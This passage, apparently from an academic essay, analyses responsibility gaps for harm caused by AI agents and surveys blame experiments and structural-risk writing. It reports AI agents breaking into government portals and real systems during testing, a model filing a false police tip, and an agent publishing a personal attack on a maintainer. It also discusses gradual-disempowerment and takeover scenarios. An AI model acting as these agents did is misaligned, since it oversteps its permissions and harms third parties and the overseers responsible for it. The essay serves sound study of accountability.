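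In June, an OpenAI agent had also broken into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one that lacked the safeguards typical of public models, to research medical spending. The agent retrieved public and non-public data, read parts of some program files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI reviewed the incident and found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reports that the activity also involved sites linked to three other Australian bodies, including Victoria's state health department.

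OpenAI apologised in a blog post on 29 September and again at a parliamentary inquiry a week later. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told the inquiry, "We should have handled our responsibilities better" (Pearlman, 2026, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). He called the breaches accidental.

The intrusion and the delay in reporting it need separate treatment. OpenAI's security team had documented the intrusion by 12 August, but the company didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, 29 days later. It sent the news to an address for tip-offs from the public, and another nine days passed before the prime minister's office heard about it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). Neither a machine nor an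 outside organisation caused OpenAI's delay. The company knew what had happened and whose portal it was, so neither test is needed to explain why it reported late.

The intrusion itself is less clear. A research assistant who broke into a government portal to look up medical spending would be to blame, so replacing the machine with a human makes someone responsible. Merging the contributors changes nothing, at least at the level of organisations, because OpenAI alone chose the agent, the task and the safeguards. OpenAI may already have been to blame, because some of its staff had seen agents going online without permission about three weeks before. But an agent researching medical spending presumably had permission to use the internet, so those sightings would have been a weaker warning here. If there is a gap in any of the three incidents, I would not expect dispersal to be the reason, and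 a machine-autonomy gap is most likely in this intrusion.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July, Anthropic had one of its models, Claude Haiku 4.5, make up example tasks and perform them on randomly selected webpages. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that one of the pages belonged to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the killings. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police stressed that these "cases involve real victims, grieving families" (quoted in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, Fortune, 2026).

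Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), and then published an account of it. In doing so, it acknowledged that the model was its own, which again falls short of accepting blame. The notice came 81 days after the tip, so either Anthropic had only just found the tip and its monitoring was slow, or it had known for weeks and made the same mistake as OpenAI.

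An intern who sent the police a false tip to demonstrate how their form works would be to blame. So would anyone who ran a simple script that filled in and submitted forms on random live websites. The script is the more useful comparison because Anthropic's instruction carried much the same risk. Nobody could have predicted that the model would reach this particular site, but choosing pages at random makes it likely that it will eventually reach a sensitive one. If one page in 10,000 had a form like this, a run of 20,000 pages would have about an 86% chance of including at least one. Anthropic could have foreseen this kind of problem and used copies of websites instead of live ones, so this looks more like ordinary carelessness than a responsibility gap.

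In each of these incidents, a single identifiable company ran the model and set its task. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, by contrast, involved two firms. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and that several models gained unauthorised access to real systems. If each firm believed that the other had dealt with the connection, one person who knew what both firms knew would have realised that neither had. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of US Representative Greg Casar asked who, "if anyone", had been responsible for reviewing the network logs. If nobody was, there was also a duty gap. Even so, two firms that work together can easily ask each other such questions, so dispersal is a much weaker excuse for them than for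 80 competing lenders.

### When the many hands are machines

OpenAI's agents had worked together for months before the Hugging Face breach, Fortune (2026) reported from a talk by two of the company's staff. The breach therefore involved many hands in a sense, but they were all machines belonging to one company. Merging the agents into one wouldn't give us anyone to blame, so for this purpose we can treat the group as a single unpredictable machine.

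*The AI Criminal Mastermind* considers groups that include people as well. An AI agent can hire human "taskers" through online job platforms, and they may not know what their work is for. Suppose a user gives an agent a lawful goal, and the agent decides to pursue it by organising a burglary. It pays one person to photograph a back door, another to park a van nearby, and a third to collect some boxes. If a human had organised this, that person would be a criminal. If one person had given the agent its goal and run all three errands, she would have noticed that she was committing a burglary. Either change makes someone responsible, so the gap depends on both the agent's autonomy and the division of the work among several people.

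Another kind of case arises when many people each run their own agent. Suppose 1,000 households have agents that buy electricity when it is cheap and constantly adjust to one another's purchases. One winter night, nearly all the agents turn on the heating at the same moment, which nobody could have predicted. The local network fails, and an elderly man dies of cold.

If we replace the agents with fixed timers, each household still doesn't know how the other 999 have set theirs. If we instead merge the households, one owner has 1,000 agents whose joint behaviour she can't predict. Neither change alone makes anyone responsible. But if we make both, the single owner should have noticed that her 1,000 timers were all set for two in the morning. The original case is therefore the exception in the last row of the table, where either excuse would be enough on its own.

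### The Accountability Horizon

In *The Accountability Horizon*, Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026) try to prove that no one can properly assign responsibility in some groups of people and AI agents. They give each AI agent two scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy measures how much the agent acts outside what its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how independent its beliefs are of the supervisor's. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two scores.

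The theorem applies to groups that contain a feedback loop with at least one human and one AI agent, as when a doctor's corrections change the program that advises her. It assumes that each agent's behaviour is a mixture of what its supervisor would want and a policy of its own, and that the loop settles into a single stable state. Tibebu and Shemtaga then divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which must satisfy four axioms:

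- **Attributability:** only those who had a causal effect on the outcome get a share.
- **Foreseeability bound:** nobody's share is larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share reaches some minimum size.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

Let *n* be the number of participants in the smallest such loop, and Λ the lowest compound autonomy of any AI agent that takes part in one. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that some outcomes depend only on the participants in the loop, and that none of these participants can foresee them with a probability above 1 − Λ. By the foreseeability bound, no share can then exceed 1 − Λ, so all the shares together can't exceed *n*(1 − Λ). But completeness requires them to add up to 1, which is impossible if

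Λ > 1 − 1/*n*.

This limit is the Accountability Horizon. With three participants, it is about 0.67. If Λ is 0.7, their shares can add up to at most 3 × 0.3 = 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility cannot be assigned to any of them.

In one of their examples, doctors working with AI agents in a hospital have a Λ of only 0.175. In another, a group of financial traders and trading agents reaches 0.621, just below the limit. A third group, of elected officials who review everything their AI systems produce, has no feedback loop, so the theorem doesn't apply. These scores are assumptions, not measurements. Tibebu and Shemtaga also simulated 3,000 groups, but acknowledge that this tests only whether the model is consistent, not whether it describes real systems.

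The foreseeability bound is much more demanding than it looks. Suppose a man loads one of the six chambers of a revolver, spins the cylinder and fires at a stranger, who dies. He could foresee the death with a probability of one in six, so he can bear at most a sixth of the responsibility. Nobody else caused the death, so five-sixths is left over. The axioms therefore conflict even when no AI is involved and the culprit is obvious. Tibebu and Shemtaga also claim that all four axioms can always be satisfied below the horizon, but to show this they assume that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 1, which is false in the revolver case. Anyone who agrees with Zimmerman that responsibility isn't a fixed total to be divided up will also reject completeness.

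The theorem also has little to do with many hands. The limit rises with the number of participants, from 0.5 for two to 0.9 for ten, because each extra participant can take another share. In a many-hands gap, adding people is supposed to make things worse. That worry appears only in the non-vacuity axiom, which rules out giving 100 agents 1% of the responsibility each, and the proof doesn't need this axiom. Tibebu and Shemtaga also consider something like the merging test, in which the group's pooled foresight limits its total responsibility, and report that the impossibility remains, though only at a higher level of autonomy. The impossibility arises because the machines are hard to predict, as in a machine-autonomy gap.

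There can also be a gap below the horizon, because shares of responsibility may go to machines. The hospital's loop contains one doctor and two AI agents. The doctor's share can be at most 82.5%, so at least 17.5% must go to the AI agents. If AI agents can't bear responsibility, no one bears that part.

### Where the tests give no clear answer

The result of merging depends on whom we count as a contributor. In the automated car case, the regulator may have heard about the same fault from other makers. The merged person should have expected the crash if we include the regulator, but may have a perfect excuse if we don't. It seems reasonable to include only people who helped cause the harm, but failing to pass on a warning can be a way of helping to cause it. Deciding whether the two captains near the *Vincennes* belong in the merger is therefore much like deciding whether they should have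 spoken up.

Merging also works badly when people disagree. The lenders each knew something different, and we can add their knowledge together. But the three committee members who voted on the pay cut held conflicting views about the danger, the safety measures and the cost. One person can't hold all of these views at once, and giving that person the majority view on each question would only reproduce the committee.

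Imagining a human in the machine's place raises the difficulty Königs found in Himmelreich's definition, because we have to decide what the human knows. An intern who thought the police form was a harmless practice page would be much less to blame than one who knew that detectives would read it. It is unclear which intern Claude resembled, or whether the question makes sense.

Finally, both tests begin with a judgement about whether anyone is already sufficiently to blame. One person may think the staff on call at OpenAI made an understandable mistake on 27 June, far too small to match a break-in that would probably be a crime if a human had done it. Another may think testing powerful models for cyberattacks with their restrictions off was a serious fault in itself. Only the first person will see a responsibility gap, even if both agree on the facts.

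## How people assign blame in experiments

Researchers study how people judge blame by giving them short invented stories about a harm and asking them to rate everyone involved.

### Whether people blame the machine

Sparrow expected most people to balk at the idea that a robot could be morally responsible for a death. Kneer and Christen tested this with his own example in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2023). They recruited 398 people in the US, Japan and Germany, and kept 307 after excluding those who failed an attention test, answered too quickly or weren't native speakers. In the example, General Smith sends an aircraft to attack a factory, and the pilot bombs a column of surrendering soldiers. Some participants read that the pilot was an experienced human, and others that it was an AI system able to make its own decisions. They then rated how morally responsible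 the pilot and the general were, from 1 to 7.

Participants thought the bombing was about equally wrong in both versions. They held the human pilot more responsible than the AI by 0.89 standard deviations (0.62 in the US, 0.80 in Japan and 1.22 in Germany), which psychologists would call a large difference. But the AI's average rating was still above the midpoint of the scale in the US and Germany, and not clearly different from it in Japan. They held the general 0.65 standard deviations more responsible when he had sent the AI, so the average for the pilot (human or AI) and the general together hardly changed.

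People therefore seem to want someone held responsible for this war crime about as much when a machine commits it as when a human does. Danaher has warned that this desire could leave a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone but nobody deserves punishment.

Kneer and Christen also conclude that people partly excuse humans who work with autonomous systems. This is misleading about the general, whom people blamed more when the pilot was a machine. It is true only in the sense that they blamed him less than they blamed a human pilot. But Kneer and Christen also cite an experiment by Feier, Gogoll and Uhl in which superiors escaped punishment more easily by delegating a task to a machine than to a person. So it is unclear whether delegating to a machine generally helps or hurts the person in charge.

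The comparison between machines and people also varies from study to study. In *Who's to Blame*, Meier, Wylie and Laham tested 628 participants across three studies, using stories about driving, medicine and war. In the first two studies, breaking a norm increased blame about as much for machines as for humans. Noh (2025), in *Folk Understanding of Artificial Moral Agency*, concluded from earlier experiments that people treat some AI systems as moral agents without thinking that they are conscious or have free will. People also hold users, programmers and manufacturers responsible, even when they don't think those people did anything wrong. This makes more sense if they mean that a manufacturer should explain what happened or pay for it, rather than that it is to blame.

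How researchers ask about blame may greatly affect the answers they get. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases involving generative AI, such as one in which a system deletes a business's data. After learning what counts as legal fault, each participant divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the user, the AI system and the company that offers the system to users. Only 36% gave the AI any fault in either of the two cases they judged. The two correlations between blaming the AI and seeing AI systems as having minds were weak (0.12 and 0.11).

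### The nearest human

Nguyen and colleagues then told the participants that an AI system isn't a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again. Three participants had each given 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. One of them moved the AI's whole 15% to the deployer. Another increased the other three shares roughly in proportion. The third raised the victim's share to 25% and the user's to 45%, but reduced the deployer's to 30%.

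Of the 97 verdicts that had assigned some fault to the AI, 71 (73%) gave the user, the victim or both a larger share once the AI was excluded. This is partly because the remaining shares had to add up to 100%. But in 26 of the 97 verdicts (27%), the user's or victim's share rose by more than a proportional increase would explain.

Nguyen and colleagues connect this to Madeleine Clare Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the nearest human operator takes too much responsibility for a system's failure. (A car's crumple zone is the part that absorbs the force of a crash.) The comparison fits the user better than the victim, who often isn't operating the system.

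Cars with two drivers provide a more direct test. In five studies with 3,932 participants altogether, Awad, Levine and colleagues, in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described a car that kills a pedestrian. The car had a main driver and a second driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. If only one of them made a mistake, participants mostly blamed that one, whether human or machine. If both made a mistake, they blamed the human more:

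| Study | Participants | Extra blame for the human, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | 17.5 |
| 3, a choice between hitting one person or five | 389 | 3.6 |
| 4, written like a newspaper article | 375 | 10.7 |
| 5, also like an article, with a nationally representative US sample | 2,000 | 2.6 |

(The figures for the first three studies combine ratings of blame and of causal responsibility.)

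Awad and colleagues describe the fifth study, which had the largest and most representative sample, as a replication. The difference was in the same direction but less than a sixth of the original size, so the average American may put only slightly more blame on the human driver.

For the machine, participants rated either the car or the company that designed it, so a manufacturer may get less blame when the driver gets more. Awad and colleagues worry that juries will therefore put too little pressure on manufacturers to improve their cars. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, rumours spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but there turned out to be no evidence for this.

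A moral crumple zone exists only if the human gets *too much* blame, and blame ratings alone cannot establish that. The two-driver studies come close to establishing it, because people judge the human and machine drivers differently even though both fail to avoid the same pedestrian. One could still argue that the person should have known better than the machine, or that the difficulty of staying alert partly excuses the person. Both arguments are about what each driver owed the pedestrian.

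### Adding more people

The car studies suggest that people at most partly treat blame as a fixed amount to be divided, with smaller shares in larger groups. A machine that drove alone received 76 out of 100 points of blame for failing to avoid the pedestrian. A machine with a human as its second driver received only 60, but the human received more than 60, so the total rose to well over 100.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found something similar with AI agents. They recruited British and American participants, with roughly 50 to 80 judging each version of a story. A user called Henry tells a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly", and it decides to hack into hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, a developer has also failed to test the system's security properly. In another, the AI consists of a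 language model that makes the plan and a separate tool that carries it out. Participants rated each party's blame from 0 to 100:

| Parties in the story | User | AI | Developer | Total | Average per party |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI | 50 | 74 | none | 123 | 62 |
| User, AI and developer | 36 | 68 | 82 | 187 | 62 |
| User, language model and tool | 28 | 70 and 79 | none | 177 | 59 |

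The total rose by about half when a third party was involved, and the average rating hardly changed. A total above 100 isn't remarkable, because separate scales allow it, whereas the mock jurors' instructions ruled it out. The change in one party's rating when another culprit appears is more informative. If people had been dividing a fixed total of 100, the developer's 82 points would have left only 18 for the AI and the user together. But the AI's rating fell by only about 5 points and the user's by 13.

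People also assigned the user 21 fewer points of blame when the AI had two parts, although he did nothing different. Describing a machine in more detail may therefore make its user look less guilty. Companies could take advantage of this, since most AI agents have several components.

The developer's high rating is also evidence against a simple version of the crumple zone. People blamed a distant company that had skipped its tests much more than the person who typed the request. It seems to matter whether the nearest human made a mistake, as both drivers did in the car studies.

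These stories involve only two or three parties, most of whom did something that mattered by itself. Economists have studied somewhat larger groups. In an experiment by Anselm, Bhatia and colleagues (2022), in *Blame and Praise*, five voters decide one after another how to divide money between themselves and five recipients, who can then reward or punish each voter. Because they vote in sequence, the experiment can help separate blame for a selfish vote from blame for casting the deciding vote. Engl (2022) proposes a measure of responsibility for situations with several agents, and found in a laboratory experiment that it predicts whom people consider responsible. But five voters are far fewer than 80 lenders, and voters at least know they are deciding together.

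### Varying autonomy and number separately

None of these experiments varies the machine's autonomy and the number of contributors independently. Carro and Lagnado come closest, because they also wrote versions in which the user explicitly orders the AI to hack the bank. The user's blame in the four relevant versions was:

| | User and AI | Developer added |
|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 86.8 | 87.5 |
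| AI decides to hack | 49.7 | 36.4 |

Adding the developer reduced the user's blame only when the AI itself had chosen the crime. This might mean that a second human culprit matters mainly when the first already has a partial excuse. But individual ratings varied enough that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong about one time in 25, and the comparison has other problems.

The versions with a developer come from a different experiment with different participants, and they changed other details too. In one, the user goes grocery shopping and leaves the AI unsupervised. More importantly, the user's intention differs, since ordering a bank robbery is criminal and asking for money is at worst foolish. The drop in the user's blame from 86.8 to 49.7 may reflect this difference as much as the machine's autonomy. Another result supports this reading, because the user's blame stayed at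 49.4 when the AI was even more autonomous and chose its own goal as well as the means.

A better experiment could use the lending case. In every version, the same district loses its credit without anyone intending it. Either one company owns all the lending firms, or 80 companies own one each. The firms use either fixed rules or programs that keep learning and tighten lending in a way no expert could have foreseen. Each participant would read one of the four versions, rate how much blame each owner deserves, and say whether the owners together deserve as much blame as the loss warrants. The second question is needed because individual ratings can't show whether the total blame matches the loss.

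If unpredictability and dispersal excuse people separately, a single owner of a program with fixed rules should receive the most blame. Using a learning program or having many owners should each reduce that blame, but combining them might reduce it only slightly further, because either excuse may already be enough. If ordinary people think AI leaves a gap only where many people are involved, learning would make little difference when there was one owner. Ratings in Carro and Lagnado's studies typically varied by about 30 points around the average, so the experiment would need about 125 people per version, or 500 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference between the effect of learning with one owner and with 80.

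### Where blame goes and where it belongs

Carro and Lagnado say their results run counter to the idea of a responsibility gap, because people still held humans responsible when the AI acted autonomously. But Matthias and Sparrow claimed only that blaming anyone would be *unjust*, and everyone might blame the developer even if that were so. The developer in this experiment had also failed to run proper security tests, and most people who believe in the gap would agree that such a developer is to blame.

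Experiments can show that people are inconsistent, for example when they judge the same mistake differently in a human and a machine, but they cannot show which judgement is right. Kiener worried that singling out a few of many contributors would be arbitrary, and if the car studies are right, it may also be biased. In *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, Kraaijeveld (2019) argues that our desire for retribution cannot justify punishing anyone for harm caused by a robot when no one is clearly to blame.

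The findings do bear on one part of Da Silva's definition, its appeal to *robust intuitions*, because experiments can measure intuitions. Kneer and Christen's participants assigned roughly as much total responsibility for the bombing to a general and a machine as to a general and a man. If a machine can't bear its share, the general's share alone falls short of that total. This is some evidence that ordinary people would see a gap in Sparrow's case, though it comes from one story tested in three rich countries.

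The intuition may not be robust. Kneer and Christen suggest that people may wrongly attribute malice or recklessness to the AI pilot. If so, their demand for blame might weaken once they understood how the system worked. The published version of *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* proposes showing each participant both the human and the AI pilot, since people tend to be less biased when they can compare two cases directly. If the intuition persisted after both the comparison and an accurate description of the machine, it would be much better evidence that something is missing when nobody is to blame.

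## What confusing the gaps does to the debate on structural AI risk

Each story in these experiments involves a single crime or crash, but many researchers worry more about harms to a whole society, such as a war that nobody wanted or a slow loss of human influence over the economy. Whether anyone would be to blame for such harms depends on what excuse people would have, and the debate often treats two different excuses as one.

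### What makes a risk structural

In 2019, people who studied the risks of AI usually divided them into misuse, in which someone uses a system to do harm, and accidents, in which a system behaves in a way its makers didn't intend. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that people who use this division tend to consider only the last step before the harm. They wanted to also consider structural risk, which arises from the way a technology changes the incentives and relations among the people, companies and states that use it.

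One illustration from this debate is the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as their designers intended, and the timetables interlocked so tightly that a country had to mobilise its army quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still debate, this helped to cause a war that resulted largely from defensive decisions and uncertainty.

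AI might have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. If AI made it much easier to find an enemy's missile submarines, a state that only wanted to defend itself might feel it had to escalate first in a crisis. The resulting war need not involve any AI systems.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish these cases by asking what would happen if one person or organisation behaved differently. Stopping a malicious user, or making an engineer more careful, could greatly reduce the chance of harm. But in many situations, they say, the risk would stay about the same even if one of the actors changed. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

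This is the lenders' situation, and it doesn't require an unpredictable machine. The railways were highly predictable. The merging test also points to dispersed choices, because a single government commanding all of Europe's armies would have had nobody to mobilise against. If structural risk of this kind leaves a responsibility gap, it is a many-hands gap.

The word "structural" easily suggests that nobody is at fault, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe don't claim this. In the LessWrong discussion *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah remarked that "accident" can imply blame, since people blame Boeing for the crashes of its 737 MAX. To him, "structural" sounds more like "there was no specific person or organization that was in the wrong".

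That doesn't follow from the claim about causes, since a lender may be to blame for the risk it took even if its decision made no difference.

The structural perspective also introduces a second excuse, which the lenders had little need for. A state that waits in a nuclear crisis may lose its weapons, and perhaps its cities. Its leaders can say that holding back would have been too dangerous, whether or not it would have prevented the war. Because this excuse rests on pressure, it can be valid even for someone whose decision mattered a great deal.

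### Classifying harms by who is accountable

Critch and Russell (2023), in *TASRA*, classify harms to society from AI by asking a series of questions. A harm belongs to the first type for which the answer is no:

| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Can we identify one unified group as primarily accountable for creating the technology? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
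| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend harm? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation |

If every answer is yes, the harm is of a sixth type, weaponisation by a state.

These questions separate the two mechanisms fairly well. The question about a unified group concerns dispersal, while the questions about what the creators expected concern foresight. They also distinguish people who were surprised by a harm from people who saw it coming and didn't care.

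The order of the questions is a weakness, because once a harm is classed as diffusion of responsibility, nobody asks what the contributors expected. If all 80 lenders had known that they were about to cut off the district, the harm would still be classed that way, although they would have a much worse excuse.

Critch and Russell's real-world example of diffusion is the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage. The crash was only a case of many hands if someone who had read all the algorithms could have predicted it, and the label "diffusion" doesn't indicate whether anyone could have.

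They also tell a longer invented story called the production web. Companies adopt software that does their managers' jobs, and those that keep human managers can't compete. Eventually a group of fully automated companies trade mainly with one another and use up land, water and air that people need. The companies' aims are hidden in large networks, so auditors learn little and even boards can't tell whether their companies still serve anyone.

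In the story, competition leads the companies to automate, and opacity keeps people from noticing the danger until it's too late. In their summary of the causes, Critch and Russell mention competitive pressure and the failure to agree on when to slow down, but not opacity.

### Gradual disempowerment and accumulating risk

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) develop a similar worry into a general argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They think economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Workers have received about 60% of US national income for more than a century, which gives them money to spend as consumers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does this work instead, institutions will have less reason to provide what people want. Companies and states that keep humans in charge will lose out to those that don't.

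This can happen without any AI system seeking power. Kulveit and colleagues say the cause can be "simply" that individuals and institutions follow their local incentives, which is a claim about dispersed choices. They also expect AI systems to work too fast for people to supervise, and perhaps to write laws nobody can understand, so their argument involves the machines' opacity too.

Even if every AI system explained each decision in plain English and never did anything unexpected, a firm that kept its human accountants would still lose customers to a cheaper competitor that replaced them with AI. So the main argument doesn't depend on machines being unpredictable, though opacity would make the process harder to notice and stop.

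Early on, people could halt the process if they all acted together. Later, according to Kulveit and colleagues, recovery may be impossible, and then even a united humanity would lack control. Anyone assigning blame would then have to look back to the decisions people made while they still had a choice, as with the driver who knew about his epilepsy.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that such scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". Jedlička borrows an image from Alex Roland's history of military technology: an invention opens a door, but people decide whether to walk through it. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, and argue that growing economic power would help companies overcome it politically. But if Jedlička is right that people can organise against a technology, more of them could have helped prevent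 the harm, and fewer can say they had no influence.

Jedlička also criticizes Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024). Kasirzadeh contrasts a sudden catastrophe caused by one extremely powerful system with an accumulation of smaller disruptions that weaken society until a further shock makes it collapse. She compares the accumulation to climate change.

Accumulating harms can still be somebody's fault. In her scenario, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and trading systems react to one another in unstable ways. But people also use AI to spread fabricated videos, break into household devices and design deadlier pathogens. The final shock is a cyberattack on power grids across three continents. Whoever launched that attack is plainly to blame for it, even if many employers had automated their offices.

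"Accumulative" describes how a harm develops over time and leaves open how many people caused it. One company could wear down the public's trust by itself, through many careless product releases. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as "unintentional", which likewise leaves open whether nobody foresaw the harm or people foresaw it and put up with it.

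### Risks from many interacting agents

Work on AI agents separates the two mechanisms in some places and mixes them in others. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates them when it discusses liability. One problem is that nobody may be liable for what a single agent does if neither its developer nor its user intended the harm or should have expected it. Another is how to divide responsibility when several agents cause a harm together, even if we know who answers for each agent. Hammond, Chan and colleagues think existing legal rules could help with the division, but only once the law has settled who answers for a single agent.

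*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes harms that come from "many individually reasonable actions with no decisive contributor", which is very like the lenders case. By contrast, *AUDITA* (2026), which proposes a way to trace harms through groups of agents, describes the gap that Matthias found in learning machines as rooted in the problem of many hands. This again reduces one gap to the other, and the clinic case counts against that reduction.

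*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical AI agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. It also mentions agents built from code contributed by volunteers around the world, which makes it hard to trace a harm to any one of them. Both cases seem to leave nobody to hold responsible, but only the second clearly involves dispersed contributions, since the dead owner may have been the only person involved in the first. The ownerless agent mainly lacks someone with a duty to switch it off. This is a duty gap, and it would exist even if the agent were completely predictable.

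### "Every system works as intended"

A structural harm can persist even when every system behaves as its owner intends. People who confuse the gaps can miss this because they treat unpredictable machines as the whole problem. In the lending case, all 80 scoring rules already work perfectly, and improving them wouldn't give anyone in the district a loan. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point about AI, saying that society could drift away from human interests even while each system successfully follows its own goals.

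An experiment with AI agents shows how a system can fail to produce a good result even when each part behaves well. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked Anthropic's models to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set goals of catching at least 95% of cases and spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases would cost at least $1,445 per patient, and the models had to choose between safety and cost.

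A single agent building the program usually favoured safety. Srinivasan and colleagues then gave the same job to a team of nine agents, with a manager dividing the work among eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the most capable model they tested, the team's programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower on average than the single agent's. They missed about 16 more of the 28 patients. Agents in teams were less likely to check whether the whole program was safe, and more likely to ignore a problem outside their own part or leave it to others.

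The agents were cooperative and mostly did the jobs they were given, so testing each one separately wouldn't have revealed the danger. But one hospital or company would own all nine agents, so this isn't a many-hands gap among people. The owner could hardly excuse itself by saying that the agents had left the problem to one another.

### "Nobody could have known"

People also cite a machine's unpredictability to excuse harm they foresaw. In early 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone. Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount that commentators first blamed the car's unreliable vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, but engineers had turned that system off. They feared it would brake too often and make the car look bad next to its competitors.

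Anyone who turns off a car's emergency braking can foresee that the car is more likely to hit someone, even though nobody could have predicted this particular death. The machine's limitations excuse the engineers only if they had good reason to think that some other precaution would work equally well.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the crash to show how pressure leads people to take risks. The engineers wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. This pressure may make the engineers less to blame and the people above them more so. Still, changing one decision would have reduced the risk, because the car would probably have stopped if the brake had been on.

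Opacity can provide the same kind of cover. In another of Critch and Russell's invented stories, automated tests lead a company to a strategy of gaining users by making them cause problems for one another that only its products can solve. Employees complain, but the company keeps putting off changes to a profitable strategy. Outside auditors can't make sense of the system, so they find no fault. The company can truthfully say that nobody understands exactly how its system works, but its own employees had told it what might be going wrong.

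### "Too many people were involved"

Another error is to cite dispersed contribution when the failure can be traced to one developer. Suppose a company sells an app that tells parents how much medicine to give a sick child. One outside firm supplied the language model, another supplied the list of drugs, and volunteers wrote much of the remaining code. The company's only programmer then added a line of code without testing it. The line drops the decimal point, so the app recommends 25 millilitres instead of 2.5, and a child nearly dies.

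Hundreds of people contributed to the app, but all their parts worked. The company would have just as much or as little excuse if it had built everything itself. What matters is whether the harm came from the way the contributions combined.

Developers may still find the excuse attractive. For *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 AI professionals, one of whom could imagine a developer saying "I am just using someone else's component". That reply is sometimes fair. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that agent development is now so dispersed that no participant has a complete view of the risks, and that the makers of the tools agents use often fall outside the main categories of the EU's AI Act. But a developer can check a decimal point without a complete view of the risks.

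### "Hard to assign, so nobody's fault"

The last error is to conclude that nobody is responsible because responsibility is hard to assign. An AI agent running on the open-source system OpenClaw proposed a change to matplotlib, a popular program for drawing graphs. When a volunteer maintainer rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a personal attack on him. The agent used a human-seeming identity, and for more than a week nobody could identify the person who ran it.

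Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues use this case to illustrate a list of 20 conditions under which, they argue, accountability is impossible "regardless of effort". They found 17 of them in this case. Some are real obstacles. The software's licence disclaims liability, for example, and an agent can't be punished. But somebody had set this agent up and left it running, and until people could identify that person, they had a problem of evidence. Whether the operator could have expected the attack is a separate question.

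Responsibility can also be hard to assign because there are too many candidates. Srinivasan and colleagues mention a definition by Naumov and Tao, in which responsibility is diffused when several agents could each have prevented the outcome. If three engineers each notice a dangerous fault and each leaves it to the others, we may not know whom to blame most, but there is still someone to blame.

Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues note that companies might exploit such confusion, a practice one interviewee called "accountability washing". A company that benefits from missing records shouldn't be able to cite them as proof that no one was at fault.

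### Competition among AI companies

These distinctions matter most for the race to build more powerful AI. Suppose the companies cut their safety tests short to keep up with one another, and a disaster follows that the full tests would have prevented. The companies might blame competition, which sounds like the lenders' excuse.

But the companies are few and well known. Jedlička writes that seven large technology companies and a handful of others control leading AI research. The list is debatable, since it includes Apple and Tesla but not Anthropic, but any reasonable list would be short. None of these companies can claim, as a driver with a broken exhaust purifier might, that its part was too small to matter.

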